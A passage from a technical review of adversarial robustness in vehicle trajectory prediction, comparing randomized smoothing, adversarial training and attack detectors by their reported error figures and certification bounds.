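| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.12 / 0.34 | 6.34 / 2.71 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.57 |

Error under attack fell by between 2% and 57%. The paper describes the loss of normal accuracy as marginal at most, but the normal error of Trajectron++ on rounD almost tripled, from 0.116 to 0.341 metres, though that is still a small distance on the road. Poorly chosen noise also made predictions under attack much worse. At the highest level of control noise, the model's error on rounD under the weakest attack rose from 5.0 to 10.6 metres.

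The results for ADAPT on L-GAP probably overstate the protection. With smoothing, its error was 1.56 metres when the attacker could shift positions by up to 0.5 metres, but only 1.43 metres when the limit was 1 metre. An attacker with the larger limit can still choose a smaller shift, so the worst error cannot be lower. The search at the 1-metre limit must have missed trajectories that cause larger errors.

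The paper presents randomized smoothing as new to trajectory prediction, but Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) had already applied it to pedestrians in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. They take the median of the noisy forecasts and prove a limit on how far an attack can move it. If the attack shifts the input by no more than $R$ in total, each coordinate of the smoothed forecast stays between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ quantiles of the noisy forecasts. For $R = 0.1$ metres and $\sigma = 0.2$ metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

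This guarantee covers every attack within the limit, even if the attacker knows about the defence. At the lowest noise level, the defence raised final displacement error by 1% to 6%. But the 0.1-metre limit applies to the whole history combined, so an attacker who shifts all nine positions equally can move each by only 3.3 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues' weakest attacks could move every position by up to 20 centimetres.

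*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that a pedestrian forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true path. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies meets this condition, the certified shift is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, or 0.70 metres for $\sigma = 0.3$ metres and $p = 0.99$. For one pedestrian and an allowed average error of 2 metres, the method certified Trajectron++ for shifts of up to 0.73 metres but could not certify AgentFormer. Calculating the certificate requires the true future path, so it is useful for testing a predictor but not for checking whether a moving vehicle's current forecast is safe.

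These defences cannot be ranked by their percentages, because the 46% reduction on nuScenes and the 57% reduction on rounD come from tests with different predictors, attack limits and error measures. The comparison by Cao, Xu and colleagues is fairer because it tests every defence against the same kind of attack, but it predates the work on randomized smoothing.

### What a detector adds

A robust predictor reduces harm from undetected attacks, but it does not record that anything unusual happened. An alarm can prompt the vehicle to save its sensor data, which engineers could use to identify a new attack or a faulty sensor. Saving the data is worthwhile even when false alarms are fairly common, since a mistaken recording takes up only storage and review time. An alarm can also make the vehicle drive more cautiously, which a better forecast alone does not do.

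Detectors matter most for falsified tracks. If a radio message places a car one lane away from its true position, even a perfect predictor will forecast its motion from the wrong lane. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing cannot correct the false position, but a consistency check can expose it.

Small falsifications can also have large effects. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the 97 numbers that describe the traffic scene inside an Audi test vehicle's software. The models used these numbers to predict the Audi's own path, but their output did not control the car. Changing each number by at most 0.05 raised the final error from less than 0.08 metres to as much as 8 metres. A position error of 5 centimetres would pass most comparisons between sensors. However, the attack also altered entries that should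 be exactly 0 or 1, and a simple format check would catch those changes.

A robust predictor is less accurate when there is no attack, and a detector could limit this loss by switching to it only for flagged trajectories. On rounD, Schumann and colleagues' best version of Trajectron++, retrained with control noise, had an error of 0.38 metres without an attack and 1.10 metres under the 1-metre attack, compared with 0.12 and 6.34 metres for the original. If the detector flagged 88% of attacked trajectories and 27% of normal ones, as the variance rule did, switching would give an error of about 0.19 metres without an attack and 1.73 metres under attack. But those rates come from jerkier attacks on another dataset. If the detector caught only 20% of these smoother attacks, the error under attack would be 5.3 metres, far worse than using the robust version all the time.

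Zhang and colleagues' selective smoothing remains the main tested combination of an attack detector and a response. None of the studies above on adversarial training or randomized smoothing adds a detector to its defence. Schumann and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the noisy forecasts could indicate how uncertain the predictor is. This disagreement might also serve as an anomaly score with little extra computation, but they have not tested it, and an attacker could look for a trajectory on which all the noisy forecasts are wrong in the same way.
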